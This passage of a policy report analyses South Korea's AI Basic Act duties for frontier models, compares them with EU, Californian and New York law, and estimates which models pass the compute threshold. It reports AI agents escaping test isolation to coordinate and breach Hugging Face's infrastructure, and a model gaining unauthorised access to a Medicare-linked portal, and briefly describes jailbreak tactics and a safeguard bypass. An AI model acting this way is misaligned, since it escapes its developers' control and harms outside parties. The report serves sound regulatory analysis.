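They also make the test less certain. The decree's second condition refers to the most advanced AI technology, and it is not obvious how to measure that. The condition adds nothing if every model trained on this scale counts as advanced. Otherwise, a developer needs to know whether to compare its model with rivals' products, published research or the laboratories' unreleased systems, and on what date. A model might meet the condition when training begins and fail it a year later because a competitor has released something better.

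The condition on risk is partly circular. Article 32 requires covered operators to identify and assess their systems' risks, but an operator must judge those risks before it knows whether Article 32 covers it. A company that looks carefully for risks is more likely to find that the duty applies. The sensible reading is that a plausible concern is enough to meet the condition, and that the full assessment comes afterwards. A developer wanting to avoid the duty could still argue that its safeguards had already removed the concern.

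Kim and Hong (2026), in *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the Act uses the term "safety" in several provisions without defining it. The September draft notice defined risk as the possibility that using an AI system may infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and limited it to what is technically foreseeable. This definition gives some guidance, but it is based on use, so it fits poorly with dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model or an accident during testing.

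The decree provides a formal procedure for resolving similar uncertainty about high-impact AI. A company can ask the ministry whether its system is high-impact, and the ministry generally has 30 days to answer, with one possible extension of another 30. This procedure does not cover high-performance AI. A developer unsure about Article 24 can ask the ministry's help desk, which gives guidance on individual cases. Informal answers may be enough for now because so few developers are near the threshold, but they mean that the ministry and individual companies settle privately which systems count as high-performance.

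## What covered developers have had to do since January 2026

Since 22 January 2026, a developer whose model meets the three-part test has had to find, assess and reduce its risks, run a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to MSIT. These duties are binding, but the Act leaves the methods to a ministerial notice. That notice was still a draft on 24 August, when BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted comments. BSA wrote that the duties were then based on the Act, the Enforcement Decree and non-binding guidelines.

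For at least seven months, developers had a binding duty but only advisory instructions for carrying it out. The duty applied even without the notice, but the ministry was in a weaker position in any dispute about method, because a developer that had made a serious attempt to comply could answer that no rule prescribed a different one. That defense would not have been available to a developer that had done nothing.

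The safety guidelines MSIT released on 22 January are the main source of advice. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, they cover who has the duty and how to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, monitor the system, respond to incidents, and submit the results. The ministry's September 2025 drafts on the same duty add some detail, as does its guideline for operators of high-impact AI, which concerns a different class of system but describes much of the same work.

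### Deciding who has the duty

The developer decides for itself whether its system meets the test. It makes sense to keep a dated note of the planned training compute and the reasoning on the other two conditions. Article 32 does not require a developer that concludes its system falls outside the class to tell anyone, so the ministry may never see the reasoning in borderline cases.

In practice, the ministry applies the requirements to the model's developer, although the Act's wording could also cover a company that only builds a service on someone else's model. The ministry's August 2026 draft, as BSA describes it, proposed adding any operator whose changes to a model bring that model into the covered class.

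### Identifying and evaluating risks

Article 32 requires the developer to identify risks across the whole AI lifecycle. In its guideline for high-impact AI, the Ministry of Science and ICT defines the lifecycle as running from development through deployment and operation to disposal. Under that definition, the developer has to consider the theft of a partly trained model and what happens to an old model's parameters after the service closes.

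Article 32 does not name specific dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model, and Digital Policy Alert's summary of the guidelines refers only to "reasonably foreseeable risks". The decree's third condition gives some direction by mentioning life, physical safety and fundamental rights. A chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent plainly endangers life. A cyberattack that empties bank accounts fits less clearly, but BSA points out that South Korea's constitution protects property as a fundamental right, along with privacy, equality and free expression. Loss of control is harder to place because it is a possible cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. A model that evades its developer's controls in an internal test may not injure anyone or violate anyone's rights.

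Some foreign rules are more specific. According to BSA's summary, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

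A developer that already assesses these dangers for California or the EU could reasonably start from the same list in South Korea. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the ministry's draft guidelines referred to EU and American standards so companies could align their work across countries. The developer would probably have to give more attention to ordinary rights violations, such as a chatbot revealing personal data from its training text.

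To evaluate a risk, the developer has to consider both its likelihood and its severity. The high-impact guideline defines risk by these two factors, and the August 2026 draft notice repeats the definition word for word. A one-in-a-million failure that could kill thousands of people may therefore matter more than a daily error in train times.

The draft safety guidelines included good practices for red-teaming, according to Baker Botts. Red-teamers attack a model as a malicious user would, for example by claiming to be chemistry teachers or by splitting a forbidden question into harmless parts. The high-impact guideline advises companies that use an open model to look up reported jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and then test the model's responses. It sets a higher standard for companies that build their own models, on the assumption that they can inspect all the internal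 causes of a problem and analyse risk precisely from the parameters.

That assumption is too optimistic for large language models. Researchers can detect some of what happens inside them, but nobody can yet identify all of a model's dangerous abilities from its parameters, so behavioural tests remain the main evidence even for the company that trained it. The guideline's other suggestion, a testing team separate from the developers, is more useful because people who built a model have reason to hope it passes.

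### Reducing the risks

The Act requires developers to mitigate the risks they find but does not specify by how much. The high-impact guideline describes risk management as reducing risk to an acceptable level, but does not define that level. It also reproduces practices from the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including deciding whether to go ahead with development or deployment at all. This practice resembles the promise AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 not to release a model with intolerable risks. But the guideline is advisory and was written for another class of AI, and a company can still decide to go ahead.

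The guideline lists retraining and changing the model's parameters as remedies for companies that build their own models. Companies that use open models can add filters, rewrite the model's standing instructions, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on selected examples. Large developers use all of these methods.

Perez describes an American case from June 2026 in which a safeguard needed repair soon after release. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers, programs that detected questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and diverted them to a weaker model. Three days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access, citing a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and worldwide service resumed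 on 1 July. If Article 32 applied to such a model, the original classifiers would count as mitigation, but the developer would also need a way to find out about the bypass and close it.

### Monitoring and responding to incidents

The Act requires a risk management system, and the guidelines add advice on continuous monitoring, internal escalation and external reporting. Internal escalation means deciding in advance which staff must be told about a problem and who may act on it. The August draft would also require separate reports to the ministry after each incident, the first within 24 hours.

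BSA notes that a developer may not learn of an incident involving its model in another company's product unless that company reports it. A developer that sells access to a covered model should therefore require its customers by contract to report incidents, because otherwise its monitoring will cover only its own chatbot.

Incidents can also begin before release. In the July 2026 case mentioned earlier, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during an internal test, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A system that monitored only customers' conversations would have missed this. Because Article 32 does not limit incidents to products on the market, a cautious developer would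 monitor its internal tests too.

Perez's review of 1,213 incidents of AI harm also gives a reason to plan how to stop a system. In roughly 80 per cent of cases, nobody stopped the system, though the exact share deserves some caution because two language models coded them. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms. Article 32 does not require a means of shutdown, but the high-impact guideline refers to one, again through the NIST framework, which recommends a mechanism for replacing or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways.

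### Records and submission

The developer must submit the results of this work to the minister. "Results" could mean a short statement that the developer tested for certain dangers and reduced them, or a long file with test data. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guidelines explained how to document the results and what evidence to provide. Without evidence, a ministry official could not tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

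Article 32 does not set a period for keeping records. Operators of high-impact AI must keep theirs for five years, which is a sensible period for developers of high-performance AI to adopt.

There has also been no binding deadline for submitting results. Baker Botts reports that the September 2025 draft notice would have required developers to submit them three months after confirmation (presumably that the duty applied), one month after a material change or a new risk, seven days after a serious incident, and every year after that. But the ministry was still consulting on a first version of the notice in August 2026, so this timetable never took effect in that form. Neither the Act nor Shin & Kim's summary of the decree gives another date. A developer that has submitted nothing could say it is still preparing its results, and the ministry would have trouble showing that it was late.

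### What developers do not have to do

Article 32 does not require a developer to publish a safety framework, let outsiders test the model or obtain approval before release. The rest of the Act does not appear to require these steps either. None of the article headings listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute refers to a licence or to approval before release, and Article 30 concerns "support for" verification and certification. A developer can therefore release a covered model as soon as training ends.

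The AI Basic Act has no shutdown rule, which is not unusual among AI laws. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system.

The lack of outside testing is more serious, because the ministry depends on the developer's own account of its model. The high-impact guideline advises larger operators to obtain an evaluation from an independent internal unit or certification from an outside body. A developer of high-performance AI is free to do the same, and an outside evaluation would make its submission more credible.

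### An example: a foreign chatbot

Suppose an American company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice the compute threshold, and launch it as a chatbot in South Korea on 1 September 2026. The company wants the model to compete with the best available, and its previous model could answer advanced questions about toxic chemicals. In March, before training starts, the company concludes that the new model will meet all three conditions and records its reasons. The company is large enough to need a domestic representative in Korea, so it appoints one.

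The company then lists the foreseeable risks, including help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, theft of the model's parameters, and actions by the model outside its test environment. The company starts working on the last two immediately because they can happen during training.

Training ends on 1 July. The red team tries 10,000 times in English to get nerve agent instructions from the model and succeeds five times. In Korean, it succeeds 50 times out of 10,000, because the company trained the model's refusals mostly on English examples. If people in Korea made 2,000 such attempts a month, the company could expect about ten to succeed.

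The company trains the model on Korean examples until the success rate in Korean falls to the English rate, which would leave one success a month. It then adds a filter that catches nine in ten of the remaining answers, which leaves slightly more than one a year. The true figure could be much higher, because a person who finds a working method can repeat and share it. No Korean rule determines whether one success a year is acceptable. The company has to decide that itself, and should record who decided and why.

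The chatbot launches on 1 September without approval from the ministry. In October a user posts a new jailbreak online. The company's monitoring team notices a rise in chemistry questions with the same odd wording, blocks the method within hours and tests variations of it in other languages. The Act requires this response but not a separate report of the incident, though the guidelines advise external reporting.

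The domestic representative submits the results. A sensible file would contain a description of the model and its training compute, the list of risks, the tests and success rates in both languages, the safeguards, and the procedure for incidents. If the company voluntarily followed the September 2025 timetable and counted from the end of training, it would submit the file by 1 October. By then, Korean users would have had the chatbot for a month. If, on 10 November, the company gave the chatbot the ability to operate a computer, it would send an update by 10 December.

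### When the system is also high-impact AI

The company might also offer its model as a tool for screening job applicants. Hiring is a listed field for high-impact AI, so if the tool could significantly affect applicants' rights, the company would have the duties for both classes.

| | High-performance AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Required across the lifecycle | Required |
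| Explaining results, protecting users, human supervision | Not in Article 32 | Required |
| Submission to MSIT | Results required | No routine submission |
| Publication | Not required | Main points of the plans, user protection measures, supervisors' names and contact details |
| Records | No period set | Five years |
| Prior assessment of effects on fundamental rights | No separate duty | Operator must make efforts to carry one out |

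Cooley lists user protection measures among the possible duties for high-performance AI, but the Act requires them only for high-impact AI. It is odd that a company must post the name of the person who supervises its hiring tool, either at its premises or on its website, but can withhold its whole assessment of chemical weapons risk from everyone except the ministry. Some of that assessment should stay secret because it could help an attacker, but a general description of the company's safety policy doesn't need to be secret.

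Compliance with Article 32 does not formally count towards the high-impact duties. Article 34 gives credit for equivalent measures only if they were taken under other statutes, in cases listed in an annex to the decree, and Article 32 is part of the same Act. High-impact measures don't count towards Article 32 either, because it has no clause that accepts them as a substitute.

The company can still reuse much of its work for both sets of duties. Under the high-impact guideline, operators can cite existing internal documents that cover the required content and assign existing staff to the risk management roles, though the guideline recommends that these staff be independent of the development team. One risk policy and one incident team could serve both sets of duties. The tests overlap less. An assessment of nerve agent risks does not show whether the hiring tool rejects qualified women,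 and the Article 32 work does not provide the explanation a rejected applicant will want.

If a Korean recruitment firm instead builds the hiring tool on the American model, the American company keeps the Article 32 duty for the model, and the recruitment firm counts as the developer of a high-impact system. The recruitment firm cannot rely on high-impact measures that the American company never took.

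To explain how its tool reaches decisions, the recruitment firm will need information about the model's training data and known weaknesses. The decree lets an AI-using operator ask the developer for this information, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. It is also unclear whether a firm that now counts as a developer can still use this provision, although the Act allows one company to be both kinds of operator. The firm would do better to secure the information by contract before it builds the tool.

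## Whether South Korea was the first to regulate frontier AI

When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, The Korea Herald reported that South Korea had become the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, and that officials called them a "world-first legislative step". But two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was not boasting about being first and had started from "the most basic level of global consensus".

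South Korea was probably the first single country to require, in a national statute, that developers manage the risks of AI systems selected mainly by their training compute. However, comparable duties had already applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since 1 January 2026.

### The grounds for the claim

Jie supports the claim by arguing that EU law regulates AI by its use, in fields such as health care, recruitment and law enforcement, while Korean law applies technical thresholds such as training compute.

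This comparison uses the wrong parts of the two laws. The EU's AI Act has a class for sensitive uses that resembles South Korea's high-impact AI, but the counterpart of Article 32 is the EU's separate set of rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 51 of the EU law for the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. MSIT knew this, since it had cited the same figure when it consulted on the decree. Officials may have been comparing South Korea only with other single countries, but Jie reports no such qualification.

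The claim spread without much checking. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* repeated it almost word for word. Other outlets made different claims that are easy to confuse with it. Digital Today, for example, called the Act the first basic law anywhere to take effect that covers both AI promotion and regulation. That claim is easier to defend, but it concerns the Act's structure and doesn't show who regulated frontier AI first.

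The Financial News editorial *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) claimed that South Korea would be the first to put a comprehensive AI law into full operation. Business Today's *South Korea Enacts Landmark AI Law* (2026) cites Reuters for the same comparison with the EU, which is introducing its law in stages. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, which supports the claim for the law as a whole. But the EU's staged introduction is evidence against South Korea being first to regulate frontier AI, because the EU introduced its rules for general-purpose models before most of its rules for high-risk uses.

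### The laws compared

Article 113 of the EU's AI Act applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delays the article on fines for their providers until 2 August 2026. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the European Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers began on the later date as planned. Article 111 gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026 the European duties therefore covered only models released since August 2025, but a developer launching a new frontier model in Europe after that date had to comply at once.

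California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The first version of New York's RAISE Act, enacted in 2025, would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. An amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the text and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

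| | South Korea | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | AI business operators, in practice the model's developer | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| Compute figure | At least 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
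| Other conditions | Most advanced technology; risk of broad and serious effects | Provider can rebut the presumption; Commission can designate smaller models | General-purpose model; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Same as California, with a link to New York |
| Main duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run an incident system; submit results | Test the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from attack | Follow a safety framework; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Follow a safety framework; report critical incidents; register |
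| Publication | None | Summary of training content | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (about $20,000), for disobeying an order | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

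The EU's figure is 10<sup>25</sup>, not 10<sup>26</sup> as some comparisons state. The difference affects real models. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. EU law presumes that such a model has systemic risk, but the model is below the thresholds in South Korea, California and New York.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides, whereas in South Korea the developer decides alone.

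The New York bill settles two questions about counting computation that Article 32 leaves open. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The bill also covers a company that has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold, so a developer's duties can begin before the count reaches 10<sup>26</sup>.

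The laws also cover different harms. In New York, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. California's law also bases its duties on "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU, according to research that Schwab and colleagues review. If a chatbot exposed the medical records of a million people and nobody was hurt, that could be a serious effect on fundamental rights under the Korean decree. European law also counts harm to fundamental rights, but the leak would not be a catastrophic risk in New York.

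One could defend the Korean claim by arguing that the American laws concern transparency and don't set safety requirements. A large developer in California or New York must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but it chooses how strict the framework is. New York's law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the company reduces catastrophic risks and secures unreleased models, but sets no minimum standard for either.

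Article 32, by contrast, requires a developer to reduce its risks whether or not it has promised to, though it sets no minimum standard either. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. Outsiders can also read the framework and notice a breach, but they cannot read what a developer submits to MSIT. The American laws are safety requirements in any useful sense, even though they rely on publication to work.

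The defence fails against the EU. According to ZDNet Korea, the EU requires risk assessment and mitigation, as Article 32 does, but also model testing, serious incident reports and protection against cyberattack. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU penalty is $300 million, about 15,000 times the Korean maximum.

### The different meanings of "first"

South Korea was not the first jurisdiction to bring frontier AI duties into force. The European duties took effect 173 days before the Korean ones, and the Californian duties 21 days before. South Korea was not the first to adopt a law either, although it did so before California. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, the National Assembly passed the Korean Act that December, and California followed in September 2025.

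The claim that South Korea was first is easier to defend if it is limited to single countries, since the EU is not a country. But the EU's AI Act applies directly in 27 countries, so a developer offering a new frontier model in France had safety duties there before it had any in South Korea. Those duties came from a law France shared with the rest of the EU, whereas South Korea passed its own.

The United States is harder to rule out. OECD's page on the Act calls South Korea the second country to enact such foundational legislation and places President Biden's 2023 executive order before it. The order was not legislation, but while in force it imposed reporting duties on the developers of the largest models. South Korea can therefore be the first country only if "safety requirements" means duties to manage risk, not reporting alone.

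China also had binding rules earlier. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that are capable of influencing public opinion. The measures regulate frontier AI because they cover the country's most capable chatbots, but they don't treat it as a separate class. They also cover much weaker chatbots, and they deal largely with content.

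South Korea has the strongest claim to being first if "first" means a national statute with risk management duties specifically for the most capable AI. The American order was not a statute, California's law is a state law, and China's measures are administrative rules for a wider group of services. Japan passed a national AI law in 2025, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that it relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies.

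A binding law of this kind is still unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including South Korea and the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. They also found that no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. Article 32 requires risk assessment, but the study treats that as a separate category and counts an evaluation duty only if the provision identifies what to measure, which Article 32 does not. South Korea may have been the first country to legislate for risk management of frontier AI, but it has not made any particular test compulsory.

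South Korea was not the first to enforce such rules either. Its government began with a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions, and it believed in January 2026 that no existing model met the test. When the Korean Act took effect, California was the only one of the three jurisdictions that could already penalize a frontier developer for neglecting its duties. The EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, when the Korean grace period was still running.

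### Frontier AI laws after January 2026

Illinois became the third American state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Californian and New York laws do not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois audits are annual and apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

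New York opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Companies must register by 1 January 2027. The law's registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires them to renew at least every two years and share the cost of administering the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

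New York must publish a list of the developers that register. South Korea has no equivalent, so the public cannot tell which companies, if any, accept that Article 32 applies to them. New York's list could help, because a company belongs on it only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a listed company also offered that model in South Korea, MSIT would have good reason to question it. The list would not show whether the other two Korean conditions were met, and it would leave out developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

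Australia announced its plan on the same day that New York opened its portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislation covering all frontier AI companies operating in the country and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. The plan followed a review the government commissioned after OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches.

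These are proposals, and the government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. That resembles the second condition of the Korean test, but Australia had announced no accompanying compute figure. If the final law required independent evaluation, it would go further than Article 32. Australia has also claimed to be first. In July, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) used "world-first" to describe the government's broader AI framework.

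There is little evidence that any of these governments drew on South Korea. Morrison Foerster traces the Illinois law largely to those of California and New York. The New York bill's opening findings mention the state's own AI industry and the safety frameworks that leading developers had already published voluntarily, but no foreign laws. Albanese's plan followed an incident in Australia. The similar thresholds are not evidence of Korean influence either, since South Korea took the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold from American policy.

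EU rules may also influence future changes to South Korea's Act. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads a Korean association for AI law, told 이 and 남 that the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the Act's provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether the EU's AI Act changes what companies do abroad even if no other government copies it. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for dangerous abilities. If European rules lead a developer to train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions,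 users in Seoul normally get the same model. For a company that already complied in Europe, Article 32 would then mainly add the submission to MSIT and any testing specific to Korean users.

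## Which models meet the test

Most leading developers do not publish how much computation they used to train their models. Public information about which models exceed the Korean threshold comes mainly from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates training compute from outside the companies and keeps a database of more than 3,500 models.

### How many models are above the compute threshold

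When the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, no model was known to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* takes this from Epoch AI's data as of 30 December 2024, which showed around 20 models above the European figure of 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

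A table that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2025 lists 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch estimates Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a figure it rates as high-precision and bases on training time, available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. The only other model with an estimate above the Korean threshold is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch calls that figure speculative and thinks the true total was probably between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below it, at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Several of the strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

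Hardly any of these totals come from the developers. Inflection AI, an exception, published the figure for Inflection-2 in a blog post. Where a developer discloses little, Epoch often estimates training compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's database gives wider margins: a factor of three for "confident" estimates, ten for "likely" ones and thirty for "speculative" ones. Grok-3 would still be above the threshold if Epoch had overestimated its training compute by a factor of three. But for a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, a range too wide to decide whether a company has a legal duty.

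For the later dates the best guide is a projection that Epoch made in May 2025.

| Date | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | None known | Epoch's database |
| Mid-2025 | Grok-3, possibly Claude Opus 4 and some models without a figure | Epoch's estimates |
| Start of 2026 | About 10 | Epoch's projection |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 if investment stalls, 80 if it booms) | Epoch's projection |

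Epoch counts training runs, so it treats the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and its further-trained version, DeepSeek-R1, as one. Article 32 applies to systems, and a count of systems could be considerably higher. Epoch also leaves out models that their developers never reveal.

The projection's accuracy so far is hard to check. In a summary that includes data from July 2026, Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would use around ten times as much compute as Grok 4's.

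Either the biggest training runs have grown more slowly, or developers now disclose too little for anyone to estimate them. There is some evidence for slower growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls reports from late 2024 that companies were getting too little in return for scaling up pretraining, the long first stage of training, and says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment. But it also argues that the race to scale up isn't over. Secrecy is at least as likely an explanation. At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that two models, both from xAI, are above the threshold, but the true number is probably in the tens.

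Grok 4 is the clearest foreign case. Its estimated training compute is five times the threshold, so it would meet the compute condition even if the true figure were only a quarter of the estimate. A training run of the estimated size would take 100,000 of the chips described earlier about 145 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

### The ministry's position in January 2026

On the day the Act took effect, Jie reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. This was almost certainly wrong about training compute, since Grok-3 had been available for eleven months and Grok 4 for six.

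The ministry may have been relying on the other two conditions, but they don't easily explain its position. Some system always uses the most advanced technology, so the technology condition could exclude every model above 10<sup>26</sup> only if the most advanced models were all smaller. The risk condition could exclude them all only if the ministry thought that no model of this size raised a concern of broad and serious effects, which would be strange when it had just put the Act's safety duty into effect.

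A simpler explanation is that the ministry counted only models whose developers had confirmed a compute figure. Compute rules elsewhere have the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on figures that companies report and have no independent way to check them. If that was the ministry's reasoning, it could accurately have said that it had confirmed no model above the threshold. Instead it made the stronger claim that no model met the criteria, which gave developers a reason not to check closely whether their own models did.

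The list of covered models was still unclear in November 2026, when ZDNet Korea set out the three conditions without naming a model that met them.

### Korean models

South Korea's largest language models come from a government programme, the national foundation model project. MSIT gives selected teams chips and data and drops the weaker teams in a competition held every six months until 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). In August 2026 the ministry announced that Epoch had listed the latest models of all four remaining teams as "notable".

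That listing does not affect whether a model falls under Article 32. A model can qualify as notable by setting a record on a recognised test, attracting many users or citations, or costing more than a million dollars to develop. Training a model at the Korean threshold costs roughly 140 times that amount. Epoch's mid-2025 table of 33 models includes none from Korea, so no Korean model was then known to have reached even the European threshold.

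SK Telecom's A.X K1, the largest model from the project's first round, is far below the threshold. By the company's figures, it has 519 billion parameters, uses about 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is therefore 6 × 3.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is one-fiftieth of the Korean threshold and one-fifth of the European one. Counting every parameter, which would ignore the model's mixture-of-experts design, gives 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still less than a third of the Korean threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. To reach that threshold, the model would have needed about 500 trillion tokens of training text.

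The first-round models from LG AI Research and Upstage use fewer parameters per token than A.X K1. To be covered by the requirements, the teams' newer models from the first half of 2026 would have needed about fifty times as much computation as A.X K1, which is not plausible within a few months on the same programme's chips.

Senior officials also think the project is behind. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, who became the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy council in August, called for a review of whether the project remained viable and how it could "narrow the gap with frontier models". The Korean models would therefore also have trouble meeting the technology condition, at least if it requires technology level with the world's best.

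A bigger national effort could change this quickly. In *Government*, a news report for Edaily, Kim and Han (2026) describe press reports of a plan to spend 5 trillion won and secure 10,000 chips for a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The ministry replied that nothing was final. On the assumptions used for Grok 4, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and newer chips would need less time. If the government announced a model as the equal of Mythos, it could hardly argue that the model did not use the most advanced technology. MSIT would also be in an awkward position, since it would be both funding the first Korean model covered by Article 32 and checking whether the developer complied.

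Article 32 doesn't apply to the project's models, but South Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has evaluated their safety, its director Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). Kim also said that the institute has no assured access to developers' models before release. The developer of a foreign model well above the threshold can therefore refuse to let the institute test it, even though the institute has tested Korean models far below the threshold.

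### The two conditions without a number

The developer judges these two conditions first. The ministry can disagree, and a court could eventually settle the matter.

Until then, the developer can only consult the ministry's support desk, because the formal confirmation procedure is reserved for high-impact AI. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains in a column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, that even for high-impact AI, the desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a product qualifies.

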